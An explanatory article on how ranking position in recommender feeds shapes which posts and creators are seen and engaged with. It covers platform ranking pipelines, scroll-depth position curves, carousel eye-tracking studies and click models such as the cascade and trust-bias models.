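# Exposure Inequality in Recommender Feeds: How Ranking Position Affects Who Is Seen and Engaged With

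## What a ranked feed is and what counts as exposure

A recommender feed is a list of posts that software chooses and orders for one user, who scrolls through it from the top. The main screens of Facebook, Instagram and X work this way, as does YouTube Shorts. A post's place in the list is its rank, with rank 1 at the top. Users look at posts near the top more often than at posts further down, and they can mostly only like, click or reply to posts they have looked at, so the order affects how much attention each post gets. Over many users and sessions, these differences add up for creators, the people and organisations whose posts the feed can show. People disagree about how much of the gap between well-known and little-known creators comes from the ordering and whether the result is fair, partly because attention brings creators money and influence.

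### From a pool of posts to an ordered list

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) described how Facebook built a feed for an imaginary user called Juan. When Juan opened the app, the system gathered the posts that his friends, groups and Pages had shared since his last login, typically more than a thousand. These are the candidates, the posts that a system considers for a user's feed before it orders them. A lightweight model cut the candidates to about 500. Larger neural networks then predicted how likely Juan was to like each one, comment on it and so on. A formula turned these predictions into one score per post, and the system sorted the posts by score. A last pass adjusted the order so that Juan did not get several videos in a row.

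Ranking in stages saves computing power, since the best models need too much of it to run on every candidate for two billion people. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, gives much the same sequence and the same figure of about 500.

Other platforms differ more in their numbers than in their design. According to *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the late stage of Instagram's ranking scores a few hundred candidates each time a user's app requests posts, and one formula fills the top of a session while another orders most of the feed. X narrows its candidates more sharply. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the code X published in August 2026, traces a request from a few thousand candidates to 50 selected posts and then to the 35 the user gets. The extra 15 replace posts that visibility checks remove after ranking.

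Juan's candidates all came from accounts he had chosen to connect with. But according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), 36.6% of US feed views in the second quarter of 2026 were of recommended posts from sources the viewer had no connection to. A creator's audience is therefore no longer limited to their followers.

### The value model

To sort candidates, a feed needs a single number for each one. That number comes from a value model, a weighted sum of predicted engagements:

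$$s(c) = \sum_j w_j \, p_j(c)$$

Here *c* is a candidate, *p<sub>j</sub>(c)* is the predicted probability that this user will take action *j* on it (like it, reply to it, report it), and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight that the company puts on that action. Some terms are predicted amounts, such as seconds of viewing time, instead of probabilities. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) describes a weighted combination like this as the core of ranking on most social platforms. Cunningham says platforms rank this way for commercial reasons, because in experiments daily active use is typically 1% to 9% higher with engagement-ranked feeds than with chronological ones. Companies set the weights with the same goal. At Instagram, engineers tune them through live experiments against a few headline measures, as Chen and colleagues report, and the deployed formula also multiplies some groups of terms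 together.

X is the easiest place to see real weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that the company added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. The full formula has about sixty terms, and the table below applies the August weights for four of them to invented probabilities for two posts competing for the same user's attention.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
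|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.150 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0001 | −0.023 |
| **Score** | | | **0.097** | | **0.167** |

Post B ranks above post A, although the user is two and a half times as likely to like A. The weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one user's actions, not totals of past actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* therefore rejects the popular reading that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to matter.

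X adjusts each post's weighted sum before ranking it. It multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author, and it multiplies the score of an author's second post in the same feed by 0.625, the third by less, down to a floor of 0.25. If post B were a stranger's second post, its score would drop to about 0.078 and it would fall below A, even though the user would like both posts as much as before. The weights also change, so any account of what a platform favours applies to a particular date. Mick's running log of the public code, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, shows the weight on "not interested" going from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December 2026, when the weight on a like was 0.708.

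### Never selected, or placed low

A post can fail to reach a user because the system never selects it for that user's feed, or because the system places it so far down that the user stops scrolling before reaching it. By X's figures, selection removes far more posts than placement does, since all but 35 of a few thousand candidates get no rank.

Selection also depends on whether the viewer follows the creator. X applies 26 fewer visibility checks to a post when the viewer follows its author, so its filters can remove a post from a stranger's feed but leave it in a follower's. The reasoning is that a spam filter tuned to catch nearly all spam will also remove some legitimate posts, which does less harm when the viewer doesn't follow the author. These mistakes mainly hurt creators who have few followers and depend on strangers finding them.

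A low rank is less final than not being selected, at least on Facebook. If a user never scrolled down to a post that the system had ranked for them, the post went back into the pool for their next session, a rule that Lada and colleagues call unread bumping. Most users have more posts waiting than they could browse in one sitting, so without such a rule a low rank would often have the same effect as not being selected.

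The two losses look alike to a creator because both show up as a low count. In August 2026, X was testing a tool that tells users whether the platform has "shadowbanned" their posts, that is, reduced their visibility without saying so (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool*). The difference matters to researchers because reordering the list can help a post at rank 30 but not one that never entered the list. Posts that never entered the list are also missing from logs of what users were shown.

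### Views, viewers and impressions

An impression is one recorded showing of a post to a user, and each platform sets its own rule for recording one. According to the companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, Facebook calls an impression a "view" and counts one when a post covers at least half of the screen for at least a quarter of a second. It counts "viewers" separately, as the number of different accounts that viewed the post. Someone who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views and one viewer.

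Neither number measures examination, which is when a user actually looks at the post. A post can count after a quarter of a second, even if the user is only flicking past it. But the rule, read literally, misses a short text post that someone reads on a large monitor if the post never fills half the screen. The argument about rank depends on examination, but platforms cannot observe it directly, so they log impressions and researchers have to estimate examination. Exposure is the expected number of times that users examine a post, or all of a creator's posts, summed over users and sessions.

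Exposure adds up over sessions, so counting views measures it more closely than counting viewers, and the choice of count changes who looks popular. Facebook's public top-20 lists rank by viewers. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, recalculated the list of web domains for the third quarter of 2021, using software that saved roughly the top forty posts in the feeds of 1,315 volunteers. Twitter's domain ranked fourth by viewers but eighteenth by views. Ranking by views also moved the conservative site The Daily Wire up 135 places to ninth and The Western Journal up 196 places to thirteenth.

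Counting impressions favors sites that publish constantly to a loyal readership, while counting viewers favors sites that many people see occasionally. Over the quarter, NPR's links reached 694 panelists about 32 times each, and Twitter's reached 784 panelists about 5 times each. The Markup counted impressions somewhat differently from Facebook. Its software recorded every post in the top forty, whether or not the volunteer scrolled that far, and counted a post again if it was still there at the next capture. Meta did not contest the analysis. A spokesperson said the company's report was meant to show what the most people see, not what gets posted most often.

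Meta's lists still rank Pages by viewers. Each of the 20 Pages with the most viewers in the second quarter of 2026 reached more than 81 million US accounts, but together they received only about 1.6% of all views, according to Meta.

YouTube keeps two view counts for Shorts. Since 31 March 2025, the public count has gone up each time a Short starts to play or replay, with no minimum watch time. YouTube kept the older, stricter count under the name "engaged views" and still uses it to determine creators' earnings and their eligibility for the Partner Program, through which it shares revenue, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Changes Shorts View Counts, No Change To Monetization*.

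Income is the most concrete thing creators gain from exposure, but probably not the most common. Cunningham argues that people make most social media content for the joy of it, with little realistic hope of being paid. Their reward is the audience. Exposure also gives news publishers, campaigners and politicians influence over what people read and talk about, which is why The Markup's reshuffled list was news. Platforms have a stake too, because they depend on this mostly unpaid work. Cunningham says Facebook alienated good creators, notably by letting copied posts spread, and that they took their work to Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok.

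### Being seen times being liked

Engagement is a recorded action on a post, such as a click, like, repost, reply or long watch. It does not closely track audience size. Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) found that the posts reaching the most people are not necessarily those with the most likes, shares and comments.

The gap between the two has a simple structure. Someone who engages with a post has, with few exceptions, looked at it first. The probability of engagement therefore splits into two factors:

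$$P(\text{engage}) = P(\text{examined}) \times P(\text{engage} \mid \text{examined})$$

The second factor, relevance, is the probability that a given user would engage with a post after examining it. Meta uses "relevance score" for something else, the output of its value model. The equation follows from the rules of probability as long as nobody engages with a post without examining it. It fails if, for example, a video autoplays while the user looks away and the platform logs a long watch.

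The equation becomes a model of feeds if we also assume that the chance of examination depends only on rank and that relevance does not depend on rank. Researchers call this the position-based model. The position curve, *v(r)*, gives the probability of examination at rank *r*. If *ρ* is relevance, the probability of engagement at rank *r* is *v(r)* × *ρ*.

Suppose a post has a relevance of 0.10 for a group of users who examine rank 1 with probability 0.9 and rank 10 with probability 0.3. The post gets a like from 0.9 × 0.10 = 9% of them at rank 1 and from 0.3 × 0.10 = 3% at rank 10. Over 10,000 sessions, that is 900 likes at rank 1 and 300 at rank 10. The difference of 600 likes is position bias, the part of a difference in engagement that comes from rank and not from the posts.

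A better post at rank 10, with a relevance of 0.20, would collect 600 likes, 300 fewer than the weaker post at the top, so anyone comparing raw like counts would pick the wrong one. A prediction model that learns from such counts can make the same mistake, and some platforms account for position to address this. Meta lists a post's position in the feed among the inputs to its prediction of whether a user will scroll past. Other rankers learn the effect of position separately and leave it out when they score live posts. Chen and colleagues note that one ranker at YouTube does this.

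The position curve also puts selection and placement on the same scale. A post's exposure is the sum of *v(r)* over all the sessions whose feeds included it, and sessions that left it out add zero. A post included in 1,000 feeds at ranks where users examine one post in five has an exposure of 200, the same as a post included in 250 feeds at ranks where users examine four in five.

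## From position to the chance of being seen

A user who scrolls a feed from the top sees the post at rank 7 only after passing the six posts above it. The chance of seeing the post at a given rank is therefore the chance of scrolling at least that far. Researchers can derive the whole position curve from scroll depth alone. Scroll depth is the rank of the last post a user reaches in a session.

### Scroll depth and the curve

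Suppose that out of 1,000 sessions, 400 end at the first post, 250 at the second, 150 at the third and 200 somewhere further down. All 1,000 users reached rank 1, 600 reached rank 2, 350 reached rank 3 and 200 reached rank 4. The position curve then starts 1, 0.60, 0.35, 0.20. In general, if *D* is scroll depth,

$$v(r) = P(D \ge r)$$

Statisticians call this the survival function of *D*. In a medical trial it gives the share of patients still alive after a certain time, and here it gives the share of users still scrolling at rank *r*. Jeunen (2023), a researcher at the social media company ShareChat, used this idea to model feeds in *A Probabilistic Position Bias Model for Short-Video Recommendation Feeds*. In the model, each user opens the app with a "scrolling budget", the number of posts they are willing to scroll through, which varies with the person and the situation.

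It is often easier to think about the curve one step at a time. Let *c<sub>k</sub>* be the share of users at rank *k* who go on to rank *k* + 1. Then *v(r)* is the product of all the steps before *r*:

$$v(r) = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_{r-1}$$

A survival function starts at 1 and can never rise, since nobody reaches rank 8 without having reached rank 7. Users flick past some of the posts they reach without examining them. If they examine the same fraction at every rank, the true curve is the survival function times that fraction, and the ratios between ranks don't change. The derivation also requires that users start at the top, skip no ranks, and scroll to a depth that doesn't depend on which posts they encounter. Those conditions hold better for some feeds than others.

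### Four curves

The most familiar curve in ranking research comes from discounted cumulative gain, a score for search engines that adds up the relevance of the results and gives less credit to results further down. The usual discount is

$$v(r) = \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Järvelin and Kekäläinen proposed logarithmic discounting as an intuitive rule, not as a theory of how people browse. If we read it as a survival function anyway, 63% of users continue past the first post, 79% of those continue past the second, and 98% of those who reach the 19th continue past it.

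The geometric curve does come from a model of behaviour. It belongs to rank-biased precision, another search score, which Moffat and Zobel introduced in 2008. After each item the user goes on with the same probability *γ*, however far they have come, so

$$v(r) = \gamma^{\,r-1}$$

With *γ* = 0.8, the average user reaches five posts.

The reciprocal curve, *v(r)* = 1/*r*, is the discount used in mean reciprocal rank, which scores a search engine by the position of the first relevant result. Under this curve, half of users stop after the first post, a third of the rest stop after the second, and a quarter of those who remain stop after the third. The further users have scrolled, the less likely they are to stop at the next post.

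The Yule-Simon curve is the one that Jeunen proposed for feeds. It takes its name from a distribution in which most values are small and a few are very large, and its parameter *ρ* sets how quickly users drop out:

$$v(r) = (r-1)\,B(r-1,\ \rho+1) \quad \text{for } r > 1, \qquad v(1) = 1$$

Here *B* is the beta function. In the step-by-step version, a user who has reached rank *k* goes on with probability *k*/(*k* + *ρ*), so smaller values of *ρ* mean deeper scrolling. When *ρ* = 1, the steps are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and multiplying them up to rank *r* gives 1/*r*. The reciprocal curve is therefore a special case of the Yule-Simon curve, as Jeunen proved. Far down the list, the Yule-Simon curve falls roughly in proportion to *r* to the power −*ρ*, the same shape as the power law that researchers commonly use for position bias, according to *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position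 Bias* (2024).

| Curve | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 5 | Rank 10 | Rank 20 | Average number of the first 20 posts reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 7.0 |
| Geometric, *γ* = 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 4.9 |
| Reciprocal, 1/*r* | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| Yule-Simon, *ρ* = 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 7.0 |

The logarithmic, geometric and Yule-Simon curves nearly agree at rank 5, but by rank 20 the logarithmic curve is about sixteen times as high as the geometric one. The choice of formula therefore matters most for posts far down the feed, which also have the fewest views to check it against.

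The geometric and reciprocal curves look like rival accounts of how people scroll, but they can both be true. Suppose every user has their own fixed probability of going on, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each person then follows a geometric curve, but the average over all of them is

$$\int_0^1 \gamma^{\,r-1}\, d\gamma = \frac{1}{r}$$

The users still scrolling at rank 20 are mostly people who scroll a lot, so the group's drop-out rate falls with depth even though no individual user's rate does.

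The worked examples from here on use 1/*r*, mainly because it is easy to calculate with. Under this formula, a post at rank 5 gets twice the exposure of a post at rank 10 and four times that of a post at rank 20. The formula also has some support from practice. Jeunen cites an e-commerce team that found it much closer to the position effect on their platform than the logarithmic curve. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026), an audit of custom feeds on the social network Bluesky, also measures exposure by reciprocal rank. But 1/*r* falls steeply, so it will understate the exposure of lower ranks in a feed whose users scroll for a long time.

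### The ShareChat study

Jeunen tested the curves on one million sessions from a social media platform's short-video feed, recorded over five days in February 2023. The platform had randomised the ranks of posts, so a post's rank did not depend on how well the ranking system expected it to do. Jeunen fitted each curve's single parameter on 80% of the data and used the curve to predict whether the user had viewed each post in the remaining 20%. The table gives the average prediction error (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) when the test covers only the top 5 ranks, the top 10 and so on.

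| Curve | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 25 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, standard formula | 0.545 | 0.632 | 0.600 | 0.497 | 0.376 |
| Logarithmic, fitted | 0.516 | 0.600 | 0.590 | 0.504 | 0.383 |
| Geometric, fitted | 0.520 | 0.616 | 0.609 | 0.510 | 0.367 |
| Yule-Simon, fitted | 0.516 | 0.600 | 0.587 | 0.489 | 0.350 |
| Measured view rate at each rank | 0.516 | 0.600 | 0.584 | 0.481 | 0.337 |
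| Yule-Simon, fitted to user and time of day | 0.485 | 0.562 | 0.555 | 0.465 | 0.333 |

In the top 10, the fitted logarithmic and Yule-Simon curves performed about equally well. From 25 ranks down, the Yule-Simon curve did better and stayed close to the measured view rates, even though it uses only one number and they need one for every rank. The differences are not large. Over 100 ranks, the standard logarithmic curve gave a typical probability of 69% to what the user did, compared with 71% for the Yule-Simon curve.

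Adding information about the user reduced the error more than changing the formula did, at least near the top. In the last row, *ρ* depends on how far the user has scrolled on average in the past and on how far people usually scroll at that time of day. This cut the error in the top 5 by 0.031, while the best and worst fitted curves differed by only 0.004. With three parameters in total, this version even had a lower error than the measured view rates, which are the same for all users.

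Because users scroll differently, the same rank gives a post a different chance of being seen in different people's feeds. If *ρ* is 0.5 for one user and 1 for another, a post at rank 20 has about a 20% chance of reaching the first user and a 5% chance of reaching the second. A creator whose audience scrolls far therefore loses less exposure from a low rank.

Jeunen also checked whether a better curve helps to predict how a new ranking will perform. Engineers can estimate this from old logs by reweighting each recorded like according to how much more or less visible the post would be at its new rank. Over five days, estimates from the Yule-Simon curve correlated 16% more strongly with live results than estimates from the standard logarithmic curve. The correlation was 20% lower for the geometric curve than for the standard one. It was also 3% lower for the fitted logarithmic curve, so a closer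 fit to views in the top 25 does not guarantee a better forecast. All of these correlations are weak evidence because they use only five daily values.

A much larger follow-up from the same company, *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2023), compared offline estimates with a week-long live experiment on more than 40 million users. The platform has a main feed, and tapping a post there opens a second feed of similar videos. Jeunen and colleagues used a different formula for each feed, the probabilistic curve for the main one and a geometric curve for the second.

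For likes and other deliberate actions in the main feed, the standard logarithmic method already had a correlation of 0.97 with live results under the old ranking, which left little room for improvement. Using the learnt curve and correcting the logged engagement for position gave 0.98. Under the new ranking, the two methods reached 0.86 and 0.91. For passive signals, such as watching a video to the end, they reached only 0.05 and 0.17 in the main feed under the new ranking. In the second feed, the standard method's correlation for passive signals was only 0.10 under the old ranking. Correcting the logged engagement for position raised it to 0.58, and adding the learnt curve raised it to 0.85, though with so few days of data even that correlation just missed statistical significance.

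The 2023 result has held up in a modest form. Learnt curves usually beat the logarithmic default, by a margin that depends on the feed and the signal. But both studies come from ShareChat researchers, and Jeunen expected the Yule-Simon version to suit only similar feeds.

### When the posts decide how far people scroll

Jeunen and colleagues suspected that the way people leave the main feed contributed to the weak results there. Someone who taps a video moves to the second feed and stops scrolling the first. Scroll depth then depends on the posts, which violates the assumption that each user arrives with a fixed scrolling budget. When an attractive post at rank 2 draws many users into the second feed, fewer people see the posts below it.

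*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) builds its model around this dependence. The user inspects results in order and stops when one stands out enough. If she stops at the fifth result of a longer list, we can infer that the first four fell short and the fifth did not. How far she goes is therefore evidence about relevance, and rank alone doesn't determine the chance that she reaches the fifth result.

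It is unclear how far this applies to feeds. A searcher leaves because she has found what she wanted, but someone scrolling for entertainment can like a post and keep going, and may well leave because the last few posts were dull. In that case, good posts near the top would increase the exposure of those below. Shopping feeds seem to behave more like search. In *STCRank*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied a product feed at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with a large shopping business. Users left immediately after 61.3% of the product views that ended in a purchase, compared with 19.7% of those that didn't.

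A curve that depends only on rank can still be accurate on average for the posts a platform usually shows. It becomes less reliable when the platform changes its ranking, because users then see different posts as they scroll down.

### One post on the screen, or several

Kuaishou's product feed fills the screen with one item and hides the next until the user swipes. The survival argument works best for this design. The app can log exactly which items it displayed, and the chance of reaching an item is the product of the swipe rates before it. If the swipe rate were constant, that chance would fall geometrically with position.

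The Kuaishou figures suggest that the exit rate isn't constant. If users who didn't buy left at a constant 19.7% per view, about 48% of them would be gone within three views and 67% within five. Xia and colleagues recorded 33.6% and 42.9%. Exits bunch together, which one would expect if some users leave almost at once while others stay for a long time, as in the mixture that produces 1/*r*.

Short-video feeds on phones are close to this case. Jeunen could treat views as observed because each post took up most of the screen. Search pages and text feeds are harder, since several items share the screen and a log of the user's scrolling shows only which items were on screen together. Suppose three posts fit on a screen. The app displays ranks 1 to 3 as soon as it opens, so the display curve is flat at 1 for those ranks, and rank 10 appears once the user has scrolled past seven posts. But the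 user may have looked at only one of the first three. Researchers have to infer which items on a screen the user examined from other data, such as clicks or eye tracking.

When items are also arranged side by side, rank has no single meaning, and a curve with one number per rank can't describe how users examine the page. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) estimated examination on the grid of the travel site Viator. The top-left cell had the highest estimate, as expected. But in the second row the estimate rose by about 10% from the third cell to the fourth, which sits at the screen's edge, and in the third row, which usually appears only after a short scroll, the estimates were nearly equal from left to right. In image search, according to *RecGaze* (2025), researchers have found that users favour the middle of the page and skip whole rows.

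### Rows that scroll sideways

Streaming services such as Netflix and Spotify arrange recommendations in rows called carousels. Users scroll down to see more rows and swipe sideways to see more of each one. Most of what researchers know about how people look at carousels comes from the dataset introduced in *RecGaze*. In the part of the study that most resembles ordinary browsing, 87 people each chose a film on each of 30 screens while a device tracked their eyes. Each screen had ten rows of fifteen films, with five films per row visible before a swipe. The experimenters shuffled the order of the rows, so on average no row position had better films than another.

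Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, counted a film as examined if the viewer's gaze rested on it at least once. Their counts give these shares of 2,375 screens for the films visible before any swipe:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Film 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 91% | 79% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Row 6 | 57% | 52% | 50% | 48% | 46% |

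In the first row, attention dips after the first film and then climbs towards the right-hand edge. A survival function cannot describe this climb because it never increases. People may have been looking for the arrow that swipes the row, but Kang and colleagues doubted this explanation because the same climb doesn't appear consistently in the other rows. Designers include the row's title to help people decide whether to look at the row, but people looked at the title on only 26% of screens.

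After a swipe the pattern reverses, and people look at the right side more than the left. In *Riding the Carousel*, de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues (2025) attribute this to how people swipe. Users mostly press the arrow after looking at the rightmost film, and their eyes stay there as five new films slide in. If a platform orders the new set from left to right, it puts its best film where users look last. The researchers propose ordering swiped sets from right to left, but they did not test this on a live service. The change may not apply to carousels that slide by one item at a time.

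Vertical movement was closer to the simple model. Between rows 3 and 9, people skipped a row about once for every ten moves to a neighbouring row, and they moved down about twice as often as up. The exception was the top two rows, where people went back and forth. It is therefore roughly true that users work their way down from the top, and vertical movement is the kind that matters in an ordinary feed. The levels in the table are probably too high for casual use, because participants had to choose a film on every screen, whereas someone idly opening an app has no reason to look as far as row 6.

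Some researchers extend the position-based model to two dimensions. De Leon-Martinez, Moro and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces*, tried one model with a separate examination probability for every cell and a simpler one that multiplies a row effect by a column effect. They fitted both to clicks alone, then fitted the cell-by-cell model to clicks and eye tracking together. The model with eye tracking predicted clicks best and came closest to where people looked. They also found that a model can predict clicks well and still be wrong about what users examined. This is a serious problem for measuring exposure, because platforms have plenty of clicks but almost never have eye tracking.

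Kang (2026), in *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation*, is developing a model based on which items the screen can show. The user first sees the films visible when the page loads, and each swipe or scroll adds more. To reach a later page in a row, or a later row, the user must pass the earlier ones. This is the same survival argument, but with a set of visible items instead of a single depth.

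Platforms can record part of this directly, since a carousel's software can log the furthest position it displayed. Yasuda, Nakamura and Nguyen (2026) call this position the browsing depth in *Ranking Bandits for Carousel Interfaces with Observable Browsing Depth*. They define exposure at position *j* as the probability that depth is at least *j*, the same formula as for a vertical feed. From the *RecGaze* recordings, they estimated exposure of 1.00, 0.90, 0.85, 0.77 and 0.69 for the first five positions. These values are close to a geometric curve with *γ* = 0.91 and far above 1/*r*, which would give 0.20 at position 5.

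Logging depth is useful mainly because it separates films that users saw and ignored from films that never came onto the screen. Yasuda and colleagues tested this in simulations in which a program learned from users' clicks which items to rank highest. Their best program, which observed depth, lost about as many clicks while learning as a similar program that didn't observe depth but knew the true position curve from the start (856 against 877 over 500,000 rounds in the version based on *RecGaze*). A real platform is much more likely to have a depth log than to know the true curve. But the simulated users' depth did not depend on the items shown, and a log of what the carousel displayed still doesn't show which of five films on the screen a person looked at.

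## From being seen to being engaged with

The position curve gives the chance that a user looks at a post. Click models predict what the user clicks, given the items and their order. Researchers built most of them for web search, where people want an answer and a click takes them away from the list. The models differ mainly in whether an item's chance of being clicked depends on the items around it.

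### The position-based model

The simplest click model is the position-based model, *v(r)* × *ρ*, in which rank affects whether users examine an item but not how they react to it. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) attributes the model's lasting use to its simplicity and effectiveness.

The position-based model works badly when one item makes the others unnecessary. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, found an example in the logs of a commercial search engine. When people in the UK searched for "myspace", the engine normally put the UK version of the site first. In some sessions the main MySpace site came first instead, and its click rate was 97%. When it came second, below the UK version, its click rate was 11%. Across all searches, an item's click rate is only about twice as high at rank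 1 as at rank 2. A close relative of the position-based model, fitted to the sessions with the main site lower down, therefore predicted a click rate of just 21% at rank 1. The actual difference was almost ninefold because people who saw the UK site first already had what they wanted and hardly looked at the second result.

### The cascade model

In the cascade model, users read from the top and decide on each item in turn. They leave as soon as they click something, and if they skip an item they always go on to the next. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the attractiveness of item *i*, the chance that a user who examines it clicks it. Then

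$$P(\text{click on item } i) = a_i \prod_{j<i} (1-a_j)$$

Suppose three items have attractiveness 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Everyone examines the first, and 40% of users click it and leave. The other 60% examine the second, and 30% of them click it, which is 18% of all users. The remaining 42% examine the third, and 30% of them click it, which is 12.6% of all users. The second and third items are equally attractive, but the second gets 43% more clicks.

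Altogether, 70.6% of users click something. In this model, the order of a fixed set of items affects which ones get clicked but not the total, because a user leaves without clicking only after rejecting all three items, and the probability of that is the same in any order (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 29.4%). Moving the best item to the bottom would cut its clicks from 40% to 19.6% of users, and the other two items would gain those clicks.

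An item's exposure also depends on how attractive the items above it are. If the first item had an attractiveness of 0.9, only 10% of users would reach the second. The share of users who click the second item would fall from 18% to 3%, even though its rank and content had not changed.

Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested this account by altering the order of results on a major search engine and recording the clicks. Of the four explanations they compared, the cascade model best explained the clicks at the early ranks. It did better than a model in which attention fades with rank and one in which some users click the top result indiscriminately.

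The weakness of the cascade model is its assumptions that a session contains at most one click and that a user who clicks nothing has read the whole list. To test the model, Chapelle and Zhang had to exclude every session without exactly one click. On the remaining sessions, it still predicted click rates at rank 1 better than the position-based model.

### Clicking without being satisfied

A user can click a result, find it disappointing and return to the list. Chapelle and Zhang's own model, the dynamic Bayesian network model, allows for this by separating the click from satisfaction. After clicking item *i*, the user is satisfied with probability *s<sub>i</sub>* and stops. A user who skipped the item, or clicked it and was disappointed, goes on to the next with probability *γ* and otherwise gives up. This gives

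$$P(\text{click on item } i) = v_i\, a_i, \qquad v_{i+1} = v_i\,\gamma\,(1 - a_i s_i), \qquad v_1 = 1$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is still the chance of examination, but it now depends on the items above. If *γ* and every *s<sub>i</sub>* equal 1, the formula reduces to the cascade model.

The table applies all three models to the items from the example above. The position-based row uses 1/*r* as its curve, and the dynamic Bayesian row uses invented values of 0.9 for *γ* and 0.5 for satisfaction. The first item has a click rate of 0.40 in each model.

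| Model | Item 2 examined | Item 2 clicked | Item 3 examined | Item 3 clicked | Item 2 clicked if item 1's attractiveness were 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Cascade | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.126 | 0.03 |
| Dynamic Bayesian | 0.72 | 0.216 | 0.55 | 0.165 | 0.149 |

In the last column, a much stronger first item has no effect on engagement with the second item under the position-based model and nearly eliminates it under the cascade model. The dynamic Bayesian model gives a result in between, because some users are disappointed by the first item and return to the list.

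Chapelle and Zhang fitted the model to 58 million search sessions. It worked best with *γ* at 0.9, and it predicted a click rate of 95% for the main MySpace site at rank 1, close to the real 97%. Rankings based on its estimates agreed better with human editors' judgments than the cascade model's rankings did, scoring 0.748 compared with 0.730 (1 is perfect agreement). But leaving satisfaction out of the ranking lowered the score only to 0.744, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from allowing for users who click several times or give up early.

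Even with satisfaction in the model, preferences inferred from clicks differed from editors' preferences on about a fifth of the pairs of results that both covered. For "travel insurance", editors favored specialist firms, while users clicked the big brands they already knew. Chapelle and Zhang also acknowledged that some of their assumptions were unrealistic. Users in the model can't go back up the list, and they can't be satisfied without clicking, even if a result's summary answers their question.

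### Trust in the top result

In all of these models, a user who has examined an item reacts to it the same way at any rank. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) gave reason to doubt this in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. They tracked the eyes of Cornell students using Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. Either Google had put the better result first, or the students trusted Google's order.

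To find out which, the researchers ran a second study where a program secretly altered the results page. One group of students got Google's normal order, a second group got the top two results swapped, and a third got the whole page reversed. When asked afterwards, none of the students said they had suspected anything. Judges then rated the results without knowing their original order. The table counts what students did with the top two results when the judges preferred one of them.

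| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second | Clicked both | Clicked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 | 2 | 17 |

When the first result was better, students who clicked only one of the two chose it 34 times to 2. When the second was better, they still chose the first, by 15 to 9. Relevance clearly mattered, but so did rank, since otherwise students would have favored the second result just as strongly when it was better. Joachims and colleagues called this effect of rank trust bias, the tendency to click results because they are ranked high.

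The study was small, with usable eye recordings from only 16 students in the second phase. Cascade behaviour may also explain some of the effect. In the first phase, 43% of clicks on the top result came before the student had looked at the second one, so some students who picked the worse result may never have compared the two.

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, express trust bias as a slope and an intercept for each rank:

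$$P(\text{click}) = v(r)\left[\epsilon_r^{+}\rho + \epsilon_r^{-}(1-\rho)\right] = \alpha_r\,\rho + \beta_r$$

Here *ρ* is the chance that the item is relevant to the user, whatever its rank. A user who examines the item judges it relevant with probability *ε<sub>r</sub><sup>+</sup>* if it is relevant and *ε<sub>r</sub><sup>−</sup>* if it is not. The slope *α<sub>r</sub>* is *v(r)*(*ε<sub>r</sub><sup>+</sup>* − *ε<sub>r</sub><sup>−</sup>*). The intercept *β<sub>r</sub>* is *v(r)ε<sub>r</sub><sup>−</sup>*, the click rate at that rank for an item with *ρ* = 0.

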